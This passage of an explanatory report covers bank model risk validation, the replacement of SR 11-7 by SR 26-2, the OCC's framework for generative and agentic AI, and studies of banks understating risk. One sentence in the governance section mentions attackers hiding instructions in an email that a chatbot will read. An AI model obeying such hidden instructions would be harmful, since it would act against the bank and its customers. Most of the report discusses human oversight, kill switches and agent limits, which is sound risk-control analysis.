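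Validators need to check the training data as carefully as the search. Some checks are routine, such as looking for missing incomes or impossible credit scores. Missing outcomes are harder to deal with. In the data that Blattner and her colleagues used, about 38 per cent of records had no repayment result, mainly because lenders had turned those applicants down. A model trained on the remaining records learns from people whom earlier lenders considered safe enough, and a validator cannot use the same data to tell how well it predicts repayment by anyone else.

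### Finding where a model fails

A model can perform well on average but badly for a particular group. If a credit model misclassifies 20 per cent of a group that makes up one-twentieth of the portfolio, and 5 per cent of all other borrowers, its overall error rate is only 5.75 per cent. The group could be people with short credit histories, to whom the bank may be planning to lend more often.

Sudjianto and Zhang recommend measuring a model's errors separately by loan type, region and ranges of important inputs. A model might work well for credit scores between 600 and 750, for example, but poorly below 500 or above 800. Validators can also use software to group similar borrowers, which may reveal a weak spot that nobody thought to look for. The bank can then add data, build a separate model for that group or send those applications to a loan officer.

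Searching for weak spots can also produce false alarms by chance. If a validator tests 1,000 groups at the usual 5 per cent significance level, about 50 will appear significantly worse than average even if the model works equally well for everyone. Validators should therefore check a suspected weakness on fresh data before asking developers to fix it.

Validators can use sensitivity analysis to test robustness. If changing an applicant's income from $50,000 to $50,200 turns an approval into a clear rejection, the model has probably learned noise. Validators should change related inputs together, or they will create impossible applicants, as some versions of SHAP do. A stable model can still be wrong, since one that gave every applicant the same score would pass any robustness test.

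Validators can use split conformal prediction to turn a model's single prediction into a range. They set aside some past cases, measure the model's errors on them, and use those errors to set the width of the range. If 90 per cent of errors were below $2,000, the bank would report a predicted loss of $10,000 as $8,000 to $12,000. The method works with any type of model, but the 90 per cent is an average across all borrowers and holds only while new cases resemble the old ones. The range could contain the actual loss 95 per cent of the time for most borrowers but only 50 per cent of the time for a small group.

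### When the model keeps changing

Fraudsters change their methods, so a fraud model trained last year may miss this year's thefts. Banks respond by retraining the model on newer data, perhaps every month. Sudjianto and Zhang distinguish retraining from recalibration, which adjusts a model's existing parameters, and from adaptive models, which update themselves continuously as data arrives. They warn that adaptive models can overreact to short-lived noise.

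SR 11-7 called for banks to validate a material change before using it, which is hard to do for a model that changes every month. US banks typically took seven weeks to revalidate a Tier 1 model. At that pace, a model retrained monthly would need 84 weeks of review a year, and each version would be out of date before its review ended. Fifty such models would take as much review time as the periodic validation of all 600 Tier 1 models in the earlier example.

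The alternative is to validate the model once and approve a range of updates in advance. For a monthly fraud model, the bank might allow retraining on the latest two years of data with the same inputs and the same algorithm. The new version would have to perform at least as well as the current one on recent transactions not used to build either version, including in known weak spots, and change the decision on no more than 2 per cent of transactions. If it failed any of these tests, the bank would keep the old version until validators had reviewed the new one.

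This saves a lot of work, but small changes can add up. Twelve updates that each change 2 per cent of decisions could change as many as 24 per cent in a year without breaking the limit. The bank should also compare each update with the last version that validators fully reviewed, and perhaps require a new validation once 5 per cent of decisions differ.

The range also has to be narrow enough to stop a bad update. Owners will want a wide one, because every update outside it means a delay. Validators can test a proposed range by retraining the model month by month through a past crisis and seeing which updates the limits would have blocked. If the limits would have let through a version that missed a wave of fraud, they are too loose. An adaptive model has no monthly versions to compare, so it needs an extra step, such as saving copies at fixed intervals. The bank can then go back to the last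 good copy if something goes wrong.

Validating every version still makes sense for models that change rarely. A bank that retrains its capital model once a year can wait seven weeks for validation, and an error in that model could cost it far more than the delay. With a fraud model, the bank would spend those weeks using a version that thieves have already learned to evade.

### Measuring change with the population stability index

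Banks need a signal that a model's population has changed. A common one is the population stability index, which compares the share of cases in each range, or bin, with the share the bank expected from earlier data:

PSI = Σ (actual − expected) × ln(actual / expected)

Suppose a bank divides its credit scores into four bins that each held 25 per cent of applicants when it built the model. This year the bins hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent.

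| Score bin | Expected | Actual | Actual − expected | ln(actual / expected) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 25% | 40% | 0.15 | 0.470 | 0.070 |
| Second | 25% | 30% | 0.05 | 0.182 | 0.009 |
| Third | 25% | 20% | −0.05 | −0.223 | 0.011 |
| Highest | 25% | 10% | −0.15 | −0.916 | 0.137 |
| **Total** | | | | | **0.228** |

As a rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 means little change, and one above 0.25 calls for action. A result of 0.228 falls between the two, so the bank would normally investigate but keep using the model. However, the result depends on the bins. If the bank merged the four bins into two, the same applicants would give an index of about 0.17.

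The levels also apply only to this formula. Sudjianto and Zhang treat the index as another name for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a related measure with a different formula. For the figures in the table, that divergence is about 0.028 (using natural logarithms), so a bank that applied the 0.1 level to it would see no reason to investigate.

Small samples can produce a false alarm. With ten bins and only 100 new applicants, the index averages about 0.09 even if nothing has changed. The index also ignores whether scores rose or fell. If the shares in the table were reversed, so that 40 per cent of applicants had the highest scores, the index would still be 0.228, though the bank would be much less worried.

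A more serious problem for machine learning is that the index checks one quantity at a time. Suppose half of a bank's applicants have low incomes and half have large debts. At first the two are unrelated, so a quarter of applicants have both. Later, the applicants with low incomes are the same ones who have large debts, so half have both. The indexes for income and debt are both zero, but the share of applicants with the riskiest combination has doubled. An index of the model's scores may catch this if the model has learned how the two inputs interact.

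The index does not measure whether the model is still accurate. If unemployment doubles the default rate among people with the same scores, the scores do not change and the index stays at zero. This is concept drift, a change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes, whereas data drift is a change in the inputs alone.

Sudjianto and Zhang propose a way to tell whether a bank's customers have changed or the relationship between the model's inputs and the outcome has changed. The bank matches each new applicant with similar people from the original data and compares the model's errors on both groups. If the errors are alike, the model still works for such people and only the mix of customers has changed. If the errors differ, the relationship has probably changed. The method becomes unreliable with hundreds of inputs, because few people are similar in every respect. The bank also has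 to wait for actual outcomes before it can measure the errors.

### How well prepared are banks?

Only 29 per cent of the banks that used AI or machine learning told Deloitte that their model risk framework was fully adequate for it, though almost all the rest thought it adequate to some extent. About 60 per cent had added special procedures, up from about 40 per cent in 2023. Three-quarters of banks assigned less than 5 per cent of their validation staff to AI models. That share may be reasonable where such models are still rare, but it leaves few people to do the kinds of testing described above.

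McKinsey argues that one-off reviews are no longer enough for AI models and that banks need to monitor them continuously after deployment. The case for closer monitoring is strong for any model that retrains every month, since an annual review would cover only one of every twelve versions.

The obstacle to validating AI that banks named most often, at 36 per cent, was that models are complex and hard to interpret. But when Deloitte asked about models for detecting financial crime, where machine learning is most common, 57 per cent had trouble measuring whether the models worked and only 26 per cent mentioned complexity. A model that is easier to interpret would help a bank understand why a payment was flagged, but not how many criminal payments the model missed.

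## What replaced SR 11-7 in 2026, and what does it leave out?

In April 2026, SR 26-2 replaced SR 11-7, the guidance in force when banks developed their model tiers, annual reviews and machine-learning tests. The new guide is twelve pages long and less demanding for most banks. It does not cover generative AI (systems that produce text or other content) or agentic AI (systems that take actions with some autonomy), which banks have been adopting quickly.

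### How the two texts differ

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | A quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory | A "complex" quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory |
| Harm that counts | Financial loss, poor decisions, damage to reputation | Adverse financial consequences |
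| Size of bank | No general limit at the Federal Reserve and OCC; the FDIC generally left out banks under $1 billion | Mainly banks over $30 billion |
| Regular review | At least once a year for every model | No minimum |
| Least important models | Lighter review | Identification and monitoring may be enough |
| Inventory | A firm-wide record that banks were to keep | "Common industry practice" |
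| Independence | Judged by actions and outcomes, with separate reporting lines as a help | Rigour of the review counts above organisational structure |
| Serious faults | Keep the model out of use, or restrict it tightly, until someone fixes them | Corrective action "may be warranted" |
| Board of directors | Final responsibility for model risk | No stated role |
| Effective challenge | Incentives, competence and influence | Expertise, independence and standing |

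The agencies do not explain how complex a method has to be to count as a model. They exclude simple arithmetic, like that done in spreadsheets, and software that follows fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. JPMorgan's 2012 VaR model ran on spreadsheets, but it would count because it used statistical theory to estimate losses. A spreadsheet that projects next year's deposits by adding 3 per cent probably would not count, even though it relies on a forecast.

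Anti-money-laundering software is harder to classify. A program that flags every cash deposit above a fixed sum looks like a plain rule, but it may be a model if analysts chose that sum by studying past cases statistically, because the rule then has a statistical theory behind it. In a footnote, the Federal Reserve leaves banks responsible for whatever falls outside the definition of a model and tells them to let their own risk management determine the controls.

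The agencies also dropped reputational damage from the definition of model risk. A credit model that wrongly turns away good borrowers now creates model risk only if the bank loses money as a result, for example through lost business or a lawsuit. The change fits a wider policy. Mondaq's *2025 Wrap-Up Of Supervisory Changes At Federal Banking Agencies* describes a proposal by the OCC and FDIC to codify the removal of reputation risk from supervision.

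Smaller banks may still need the guidance if they use many complex models or do business beyond ordinary community banking. In October 2025, the OCC had already defined community banks as those with less than $30 billion in assets and promised not to criticise a bank solely for how often or how broadly it validated its models, according to ABA Banking Journal's *OCC to ease examination, licensing requirements for community banks* (2025). In a separate bulletin, the OCC told community banks that its guidance did not require annual model validation.

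The new treatment of immaterial models could save the most work. The bank with 3,000 models in the earlier example could save about a quarter of its review time by declaring its whole bottom tier immaterial, though it would still have to track how well those models perform and whether their use has grown. A bank could reasonably do this with a model that forecasts how many tellers a branch needs, but it would be a mistake with 200 small lending models that share one forecast of house prices. The agencies still ask banks to assess risk in aggregate, including reliance on common assumptions, so a bank should check for shared assumptions before it declares any of those models immaterial.

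The agencies accept that, for some models, studying the theory may be less useful than measuring how interpretable the model is or comparing it with other models. This gives validators some practical help with machine learning, for example when a fraud model's developers can say only that an input improved the predictions. The help is limited because some explanation tools are unreliable.

SR 26-2 keeps the principle of effective challenge almost unchanged. The agencies say that rigour matters more than organisational structure, which repeats much of what they wrote in 2011. They still want reviewers who are independent enough to stay objective and senior enough to get a model changed. Shortly before SR 26-2 replaced SR 11-7, ProSight found that 89 per cent of institutions had their model risk staff report to an independent control group such as risk management, and the new guidance gives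 them no reason to reorganise.

However, reviewers may now find it harder to stop a model. JPMorgan's reviewers could have cited SR 11-7's advice to keep a deficient model out of use, but a reviewer in the same position today has no such advice to cite and must rely on the bank's own policy.

### What examiners can still criticise

The agencies state that banks will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow SR 26-2, which is close to their position in the 2021 rules on guidance. Examiners may still act on violations of law, and on unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk.

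Suppose an examiner finds a bank pricing $5 billion of loans with a model that nobody has validated. To object, she has to show that errors in the model could endanger the bank, because ignoring SR 26-2 is not itself grounds for an objection. She might point out that one extra percentage point of defaults would mean $50 million of bad loans.

The agencies have also been raising the level of danger an examiner has to show before criticizing a bank. In 2025 the OCC and FDIC proposed a higher standard for issuing matters requiring attention, and a still higher one for calling a practice unsafe or unsound. Mondaq noted that the proposal relied on "material harm" without defining it precisely. A faulty model often does no visible harm until markets change. To meet the proposed standard, an examiner who read JPMorgan's unfinished repair plans in February 2012 would have had to predict a large loss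 from calculation errors that nobody had yet found.

Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wants the agencies to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to issue and escalate criticism. She argues that weaker examiners leave banks more exposed to cyberattacks, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*. She was writing about supervision in general, but the same limits restrict what an examiner can do about a bad model.

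### The exclusion of generative and agentic AI

The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they consider these systems novel and rapidly evolving. The guidance still covers other AI, including machine-learning models for credit and fraud.

Many banks will have systems that the guidance covers only in part. Suppose a bank uses a language model, a system trained to produce text, to read applicants' bank statements and pass their monthly income to a credit-scoring model. The guidance covers the scoring model but not the language model. Because the scoring model uses income, its validators still have to find out how often the language model gets the income wrong. If it does so for 3 per cent of applicants and the bank takes 100,000 applications a year, 3,000 applicants a year will get a score based on the wrong income.

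An AI agent might also write the code for a new default model. The guidance does not cover the agent, but it still covers the default model, because that is an ordinary statistical model and the definition does not depend on who or what built it.

When the OCC announced the guidance in April, it said the agencies would issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. Such a request creates no rules but lets agencies collect evidence before deciding whether to write any. In June, CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* still described the request as planned, and by early December there was no sign that the agencies had issued it. The FDIC published a separate request about its examinations of banks' information technology, which mentions agentic AI.

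Examiners have been asking about these systems anyway. According to CNA's sources, the OCC and the Federal Reserve were using routine examinations to ask banks where they used AI in lending, identity checks and sanctions screening, and whether they had kill switches. *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Khaleej Times, says that by October the three agencies' questions had turned to agents. They wanted to know what limits banks put on agents, whether banks could trace an agent's decisions, and how they would shut one down. Both accounts rely on anonymous sources, but they agree with each other and with what the OCC published a few weeks later.

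### The arguments over the change

The agencies mainly argue that the same practices do not suit every bank. A model of interest-rate risk may need months of testing at a bank with a large derivatives business, but much less at one that takes local deposits and makes mortgages. The agencies cited fifteen years of supervisory experience, feedback from the industry and advances in modelling. They gave no figures for what the old reviews cost or how many errors those reviews caught, so an outsider cannot check whether the savings justify the risk.

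Bankers mostly liked the new guidance. The American Bankers Association welcomed it as making room for responsible innovation, according to *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker. The article criticizes the guidance but accepts that applying SR 11-7 rigidly to language models was slowing careful projects. *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?*, a Risk.net comment piece, reports that most people in the industry saw validation as a roadblock and feared falling behind if they waited for it.

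The American Banker article objects that the agencies removed a framework that did not fit and put nothing in its place. Under SR 11-7, each model had an owner, a validator and performance limits. Agents often work in chains, with each using the previous one's output, and it may be unclear who is responsible for the final result. If five agents in a chain each handle 98 per cent of cases correctly, and their mistakes are independent and go uncorrected, about 90 per cent of cases will come through without a mistake. A bank that tested each agent separately could miss the higher combined error rate.

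The article also argues that banks can no longer count on others to pay for AI failures. Since January, insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability cover, and vendors' contracts cap the vendors' liability at twelve months of fees. A bank that bears its own losses has more to lose from weak guidance, but it also has a stronger reason to control its AI even without guidance.

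The GAO's 2019 opinion dealt with the duty to submit rules to Congress, so the article goes too far in treating the opinion as proof that SR 11-7 carried full supervisory force regardless of its label.

Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues more narrowly that fast progress may make definitive guidance impractical but does not excuse banks from facing the risks. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, is more optimistic and argues that examiners already have the tools. The critics have the better argument about agents that can move money or refuse credit. A few months without specific guidance probably did little damage in the case of an assistant that helps staff draft emails.

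### The OCC's framework for "Super Intelligence"

The OCC filled part of the gap on 4 November 2026 with *Super Intelligence* (Bulletin 2026-54), which introduced a framework to help examiners evaluate banks' use of AI. Federal agencies now use "Super Intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence, including simple chatbots, following an executive order published in October. The OCC disclosed that it had used an AI system to help prepare the framework, and that a human had reviewed and approved the text.

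The framework is mainly for generative and agentic systems, since SR 26-2 already covers the rest. It has sixteen components, which the OCC groups under six pillars. Human oversight and cybersecurity each appear under two pillars.

| Pillar | What examiners consider | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What happens if an output or action is wrong | Risk classification |
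| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | Human oversight, model risk management, data governance, privacy, compliance, cybersecurity |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who answers for it | Governance, human oversight, performance monitoring, reporting |
| Resilience | How the bank contains a failure and recovers | Operational resilience, cybersecurity |
| Assurance | Evidence that the controls still work | Testing, documentation, vendor risk, internal audit |

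#### Risk by consequence and autonomy

The OCC suggests judging a system mainly by the consequences of failure, how much authority the bank has given it, and how closely people oversee it, and less by its technical sophistication. The OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions, for example, may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts. Such an agent might not count as a model under SR 26-2 because it follows fixed rules, so a bank that looked only at its model inventory could miss one of its riskiest systems.

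An illustrative scheme sorts uses into four tiers. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes Tier 4 as the lowest, for uses that people control and that expose no customer or financial data. Tier 1 covers uses that have significant autonomy and could affect customers or finances. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) gives some of the OCC's examples. Real-time credit decisions are in Tier 1, while AI-assisted underwriting and messages that an agent sends to customers are in Tier 2.

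Suppose a bank uses a language model to tidy the wording of internal memos, then to summarise loan files for underwriters, and later lets it approve or refuse loans by itself. The model is the same, but its use has moved from the bottom of the scale to Tier 2 and then to Tier 1. Assigning a single tier to the model as a whole would hide these changes.

The score also depends on whether the bank can reverse a decision, how sensitive the data are, and whether someone can trace an output to a reason. *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), by another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, adds the system's origin, such as whether the bank built it or rents it from a vendor. The OCC did not set a compulsory formula or a fixed list of controls for each tier, so examiners can use their judgment, but two examiners could put the same use in different tiers.

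#### Why one validation may not be enough

The OCC recognises that ordinary validation may fall short for systems that give varying answers, change often or depend on an outside company's model, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"*. A credit-scoring model gives the same applicant the same score each time, but a chatbot may answer the same question about a late fee wrongly 2 times in 100. If each answer is independent, a validator who asks 20 times has only a 33 per cent chance of seeing a mistake. A 95 per cent chance would require asking 149 times, and that would test only one wording of one question.

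If the vendor then updates the model, the results will describe a version that the bank no longer uses. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists vendors' changes and new prompts among the reasons testing at one point in time may not be enough. Banks could ask for advance notice of updates and repeat a standard set of tests after each one, but they may struggle to get that notice. Only 2 per cent of ProSight's respondents thought vendors did very well at describing the hidden parts of their models, yet 96 per cent had not ended any vendor relationship over model risk failings in three years.

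An agent can also cause harm while its software runs without errors, for instance by sending 5,000 customers a wrong interest rate. Banks could limit the damage by capping how many actions an agent may take in an hour, restricting its permissions and having a way to stop it.

#### When a person approves the output

The OCC distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves each output or action before it takes effect, from a human on the loop, who watches the system act independently and can intervene. It warns that approval can become a formality if the reviewer lacks the knowledge, information, authority or time to refuse.

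Time is the easiest of these to check. If an agent drafts 2,000 customer messages a day and one employee spends seven hours approving them, the employee has less than 13 seconds for each. That may be enough to spot an insult but not to check a fee against the customer's contract. The bank could hire more reviewers, or let routine messages go out automatically and have the employee concentrate on those about fees and interest rates.

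#### What the framework requires

The framework imposes no formal requirements. The OCC wrote it for examiners and told banks that it did not expect them to assess themselves against the framework. It also ruled out treating AI as a separate category of risk. The framework applies to the national banks, federal savings associations and federal branches of foreign banks that the OCC supervises, but not to state banks supervised by the Federal Reserve or FDIC.

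Lawyers nevertheless advise banks to read the framework closely because it shows what examiners may ask. Law firms earn money from such advice, but they are probably right. An examiner who uses the framework to plan an examination will ask about permitted uses and shutdown procedures, and a bank with no answers will make a poor impression, whether or not the OCC calls these items requirements. The OCC also says higher-consequence uses may warrant more independent validation. For the riskiest systems, this in practice restores some of what the agencies left out in April.

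### How banks govern these systems in the meantime

Many banks had already separated generative AI from their other models. In ProSight's 2026 survey, 59 per cent of respondents said their institutions kept AI systems in a separate inventory, up from 14 per cent a year earlier, and 28 per cent had a separate committee responsible for AI policy, up from 4 per cent. The survey came before SR 26-2, so the exclusion cannot have caused the shift. A change that large in one year may partly reflect different respondents, and ProSight's summary does not give their number.

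AI systems kept in separate inventories seem to be tested less. Of ProSight's respondents, 42 per cent never validated these systems, and another 38 per cent did so only sometimes. By contrast, at most 13 per cent never validated the AI systems that they classed as models. Some of the untested systems may be harmless, but 44 per cent of respondents did not monitor or test individual uses of AI at all, so it is hard for them to know which systems are safe.

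Most banks, for example, labelled Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, a productivity tool and skipped validation, according to the Risk.net comment piece. Of the 13 banks Risk.net canvassed, only Bank of America and Goldman Sachs validated language models by default, according to the summary on its *Risk Management* page. The others, including Citi and JPMorgan, decided whether to do so based on the level of risk.

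An AI head at a large global bank told Risk.net that nobody can validate a foundation model, the general-purpose system on which such assistants run. Krishan Kumar Sharma, a model risk leader at Citi, agreed that this was hard, but argued that banks should classify generative systems and the applications built on them as models and validate them before use. He based this on tests but kept the results confidential, so others cannot judge how well his approach worked.

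Their disagreement shrinks if validators test a particular use. A bank can't check every answer a general assistant might give, but it can take 500 loan files that its underwriters have already summarised, have the assistant summarise them too, and count how often the assistant leaves out a missed payment or invents one. The bank could then approve the assistant for loan files alone, since the test would not show that it was safe for legal advice.

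#### Committees and shared responsibility

*Banks split over AI risk management* reports that some banks leave AI to model risk teams, while others treat it as a risk for senior leaders across the whole bank. *Model Risk Benchmarking* found that most banks in its study had set up AI governance committees alongside model risk management, but that ownership was fragmented.

A model risk team can measure how often a chatbot gives wrong answers, but may know little about privacy law or how attackers hide instructions in an email that the chatbot will read. McKinsey's *How financial institutions can improve their governance of gen AI* recommends deciding which parts of a system need only model risk review and which need a joint review with other risk teams. In a joint review, each team may assume that another has tested the answers. A bank can avoid this by naming one person who must approve the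 whole system and can switch it off.

#### The control that banks rely on most

In ProSight's survey, 71 per cent of respondents used human review to control AI, while only 22 per cent tested whether outputs were reasonable and 10 per cent measured how often systems made things up. WatersTechnology's *Few banks formally evaluate GenAI human-in-the-loop controls* reports that only one in five banks used tools to monitor that human review formally. Of the six very large banks that answered, four tracked measures such as how many errors their reviewers caught.

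A bank could test its reviewers by planting errors. Suppose it adds 50 wrong messages to a batch and the reviewers catch 30, or 60 per cent. If 1 per cent of the agent's 2,000 daily messages are wrong, reviewers will catch about 12 of the 20 errors and let 8 reach customers every day. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, or the test will overstate how many errors reviewers catch.

Investigating those eight errors requires a record of what the agent received and wrote. According to WatersTechnology's *A third of banks do not maintain logs for GenAI models*, about half of banks kept such logs but used them mainly for audits or after something had gone wrong. Only one bank, a specialist European lender, said it kept and reviewed a complete record. Reading everything may be too costly for a large bank, but a random sample of a few hundred exchanges a week would let it estimate the error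 rate.

### Britain, Canada and the euro area

Supervisors in Britain and Canada have set the scope of their rules differently. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's SS1/23 has applied since May 2024 to banks allowed to use their own models to calculate their capital. It counts methods with qualitative outputs as models, so a system that produces text can qualify, and it expects each bank to make a senior manager accountable for model risk. Canada's Guideline E-23, which takes effect in May 2027, includes AI and machine learning in its definition of a model and applies to insurers as well as banks.

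The European Central Bank's revised guide of July 2025 is narrower. It covers the models banks use to calculate capital and offers little guidance on tools such as customer-service chatbots. Banks may use machine learning in their capital models if they can explain the results and show that better performance justifies the extra complexity.

Most banks in *Model Risk Benchmarking* expected supervision of model risk to ease in the United States and tighten in Europe. A bank that operates in both may therefore have to validate an AI assistant in London that its New York office lists as a productivity tool. If both offices use the same assistant, it makes more sense to test it once to the stricter standard and share the results than to run two systems of review.

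## Do validated models turn out to be sound?

Supervisors in different countries disagree about how much validation banks should do, partly because they have little evidence of how well it works. Banks keep their validation reports confidential. When a validator finds a fault before the bank uses a model, nobody sees the loss that the fault would have caused. Every large bank reviews its models, so researchers have no comparison group.

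Comparing closely and lightly reviewed models inside one bank can also mislead, because validators spend most of their time on the models most likely to fail. If 10 per cent of the closely reviewed models fail in a year but only 4 per cent of the lightly reviewed ones do, that doesn't mean review causes failures.

A good test would compare validated and unvalidated models that are otherwise similar. A bank with a backlog of 200 low-tier models could randomly choose 100 to validate this year, then compare the errors of the two groups a year later. The bank would also need to estimate how many faults validators miss, which it could do by having two teams review the same model separately. If the first team finds 20 faults, the second finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the second team has caught half of the faults the first team found. It has therefore probably caught about half of all the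 faults, which puts the total at about 30. Together the teams have found 25, so about five remain. There could be many more if both teams tend to miss the same kinds of fault.

Economists have had to use less direct evidence. They have studied the numbers banks' risk models produce and asked whether they are wrong in a consistent direction.

### Default estimates at German banks

Germany introduced the Basel II capital rules in 2007. They let a bank use its own models to calculate how much capital to hold against its loans, and a main input was the chance that each borrower would default within a year. Before using a model for this, a bank had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years and get the supervisor's approval. The model then had to be validated every year, and the bank had to adjust it if its estimates didn't match actual defaults.

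Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied the 45 German banks that chose this approach, using records of corporate loans of at least €1.5 million from 2008 to 2012. The banks moved their loans to the new rules one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved the models. A bank therefore had default estimates for all these borrowers, but only some affected its capital. Some companies borrowed from two such banks, only one of which had an estimate that counted towards its capital. Both banks were estimating the same company's chance of default, so comparing their estimates removes any difference between borrowers.

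For the same company in the same year, banks' estimates of the chance of default were 22 to 29 per cent lower when they counted towards capital. If a bank whose estimates did not count towards capital put the chance at 1 per cent, a bank whose estimates did would put it at about 0.75 per cent.

The lower estimates were also less accurate. Where estimates counted, they averaged 1.8 per cent and were too low in all five years, when between 2.1 and 3.0 per cent of loans defaulted annually. The same banks could evidently avoid estimates that were too low, because where the estimates did not count, they closely matched defaults in 2008 and were slightly too high afterwards.

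The next table covers only the loans whose estimates counted, divided into four groups of equal size.

| Estimated chance of default | Actual defaults as a multiple of the estimate | Capital per €100 of unsecured lending, using the estimates | The same, using actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1–0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4–1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
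| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

The estimates were furthest off for the borrowers that looked safest, where a small cut in estimated risk saves the most capital. Sorting the loans by their estimates exaggerates this pattern. Some loans fall into the lowest group only because random error made their estimates too low, and they will default more often than those estimates imply even if the model is right on average. But random error would also make the estimates in the top group too high, and those were too low as well. Behn and his colleagues calculated that using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for the unsecured lending by €34.7 billion, or 76 per cent.

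Annual validation didn't correct this, and Behn and colleagues suggest some reasons. Supervisors had hundreds of models to check and looked at them one at a time, so each check involved few defaults. Suppose a portfolio contains 100 loans from the safest group, with a true default rate of 0.53 per cent and an estimated rate of 0.06 per cent. If defaults are independent, no loans will default in 59 per cent of years, and the validator will see nothing wrong.

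The bias was also hard to see in older loans, because banks did not significantly lower their estimates for existing borrowers when a portfolio moved to the new rules. The errors were larger in new lending, and by 2010 estimates were too low by about one percentage point more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before. A validator who tested a model mainly on older loans could have missed much of the problem.

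### Different estimates for the same US borrowers

In *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2014) compared banks' own default estimates for large US loans that several banks had made jointly. Supervisors collect these estimates from each bank. The data covered fifteen very large banks and 7,569 borrowers, from the second quarter of 2010 to the third quarter of 2013. For each loan, Plosser and Santos measured how far each bank's estimate was from the median of the reported estimates. One bank's estimates were on average 25 per cent below the median, and another's were 69 per cent above it.

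Banks with less capital gave lower default estimates. When a bank's core capital was lower by 1 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, its estimates were 0.07 percentage points lower on average. Across whole loan portfolios, the gap between weakly and strongly capitalised banks reached about one percentage point. Cutting the estimate for a typical loan from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent reduces its risk-weighted value from 90 to 75 per cent of the loan, which lowers the capital required by a sixth.

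The link with capital was stronger for loans that made up a large part of a bank's portfolio, where a low estimate saves more, and for loans to privately held companies, about which outsiders know less. Weakly capitalised banks' estimates also explained less of the interest rates they charged, which suggests that the people setting those rates used information missing from the estimates.

This study measures disagreement between banks and does not compare their estimates with defaults. If one bank puts a borrower's risk at 1 per cent and another at 2 per cent, the median is 1.5 and each bank appears to be half a percentage point out, but the true risk could be 3 per cent. The median is also a rough benchmark because, on average, only 2.4 banks reported on each loan. Some banks were still on a trial run and did not yet use the estimates to set their capital, though they could expect to do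 so later. Among US-based banks alone, the result was statistically significant when Plosser and Santos used the ordinary capital ratio but not when they used the gap between a bank's capital and the level they would expect for a similar bank.

### Trading losses when capital is low

Trading models are easier to check because the results arrive the next day. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected the VaR figures that 16 commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe published between 2002 and 2013. They counted the exceptions, or days when losses exceeded VaR. An accurate 99 per cent model should produce about 0.63 exceptions a quarter, and the banks averaged 0.54.

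That average is falsely reassuring because it combines two opposite errors. The banks' models were too cautious in calm markets and much too optimistic in the financial crisis. The banks had 0.09 exceptions a quarter from 2002 to 2006, 1.52 from 2007 to 2009, and 0.15 from 2010 to 2013.

Banks also had more exceptions after shareholders' equity fell as a share of assets. A one-standard-deviation fall led to 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter, after allowing for each bank's usual record and market conditions. Under some simplifying assumptions, Begley and colleagues estimate that this corresponds to understating VaR by about 20 per cent. Even if weak banks take bigger risks, that alone should not add exceptions, because a correct model would produce a higher VaR for a riskier portfolio.

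A low VaR estimate immediately reduces the capital a bank must hold, while any penalty comes later. A bank short of capital may accept the risk of a penalty because it may be able to raise money more cheaply by the time supervisors notice. In *Banks’ Next Top Model*, Sizova (2022) used records of changes to banks' risk models and found that the penalties gave banks only a weak incentive to improve their models and did not deter misreporting.

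Weak banks might also have had worse models, which failed in the crisis just as the banks were losing capital. Begley and his colleagues tested this at the boundary between the Basel Committee's green and yellow zones. A bank just inside the green zone has a good reason to report cautiously, because a few more exceptions would bring extra scrutiny and a higher capital charge. A bank that already expects to be in the yellow zone has less reason to be cautious. Banks with four to eight exceptions in the previous three quarters averaged 2.38 exceptions in the next quarter, compared with 0.28 for banks with three or fewer. The researchers argue that incentives must explain the jump, because the quality of models is unlikely to change abruptly at the boundary.

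This test is less convincing than the main result. Only 24 observations fell in the higher group, and a bank with many past exceptions probably had a worse model to begin with. Limiting the comparison to banks with two to seven past exceptions left a gap of similar size (2.48 against 0.50) but didn't rule out this explanation. The link between equity and exceptions was also concentrated in periods when the whole banking system was under stress. In the last quarter of 2008, after Lehman Brothers collapsed, the same fall in equity went with 4.35 more exceptions, but outdated models were also most likely to fail in those months, even if banks had built them honestly.

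### Did banks understate risk on purpose?

In all three studies, banks estimated risk to be lower when they had more to gain from low estimates. Ordinary incompetence would produce errors in both directions, but a bias like this can arise without anyone intending it.

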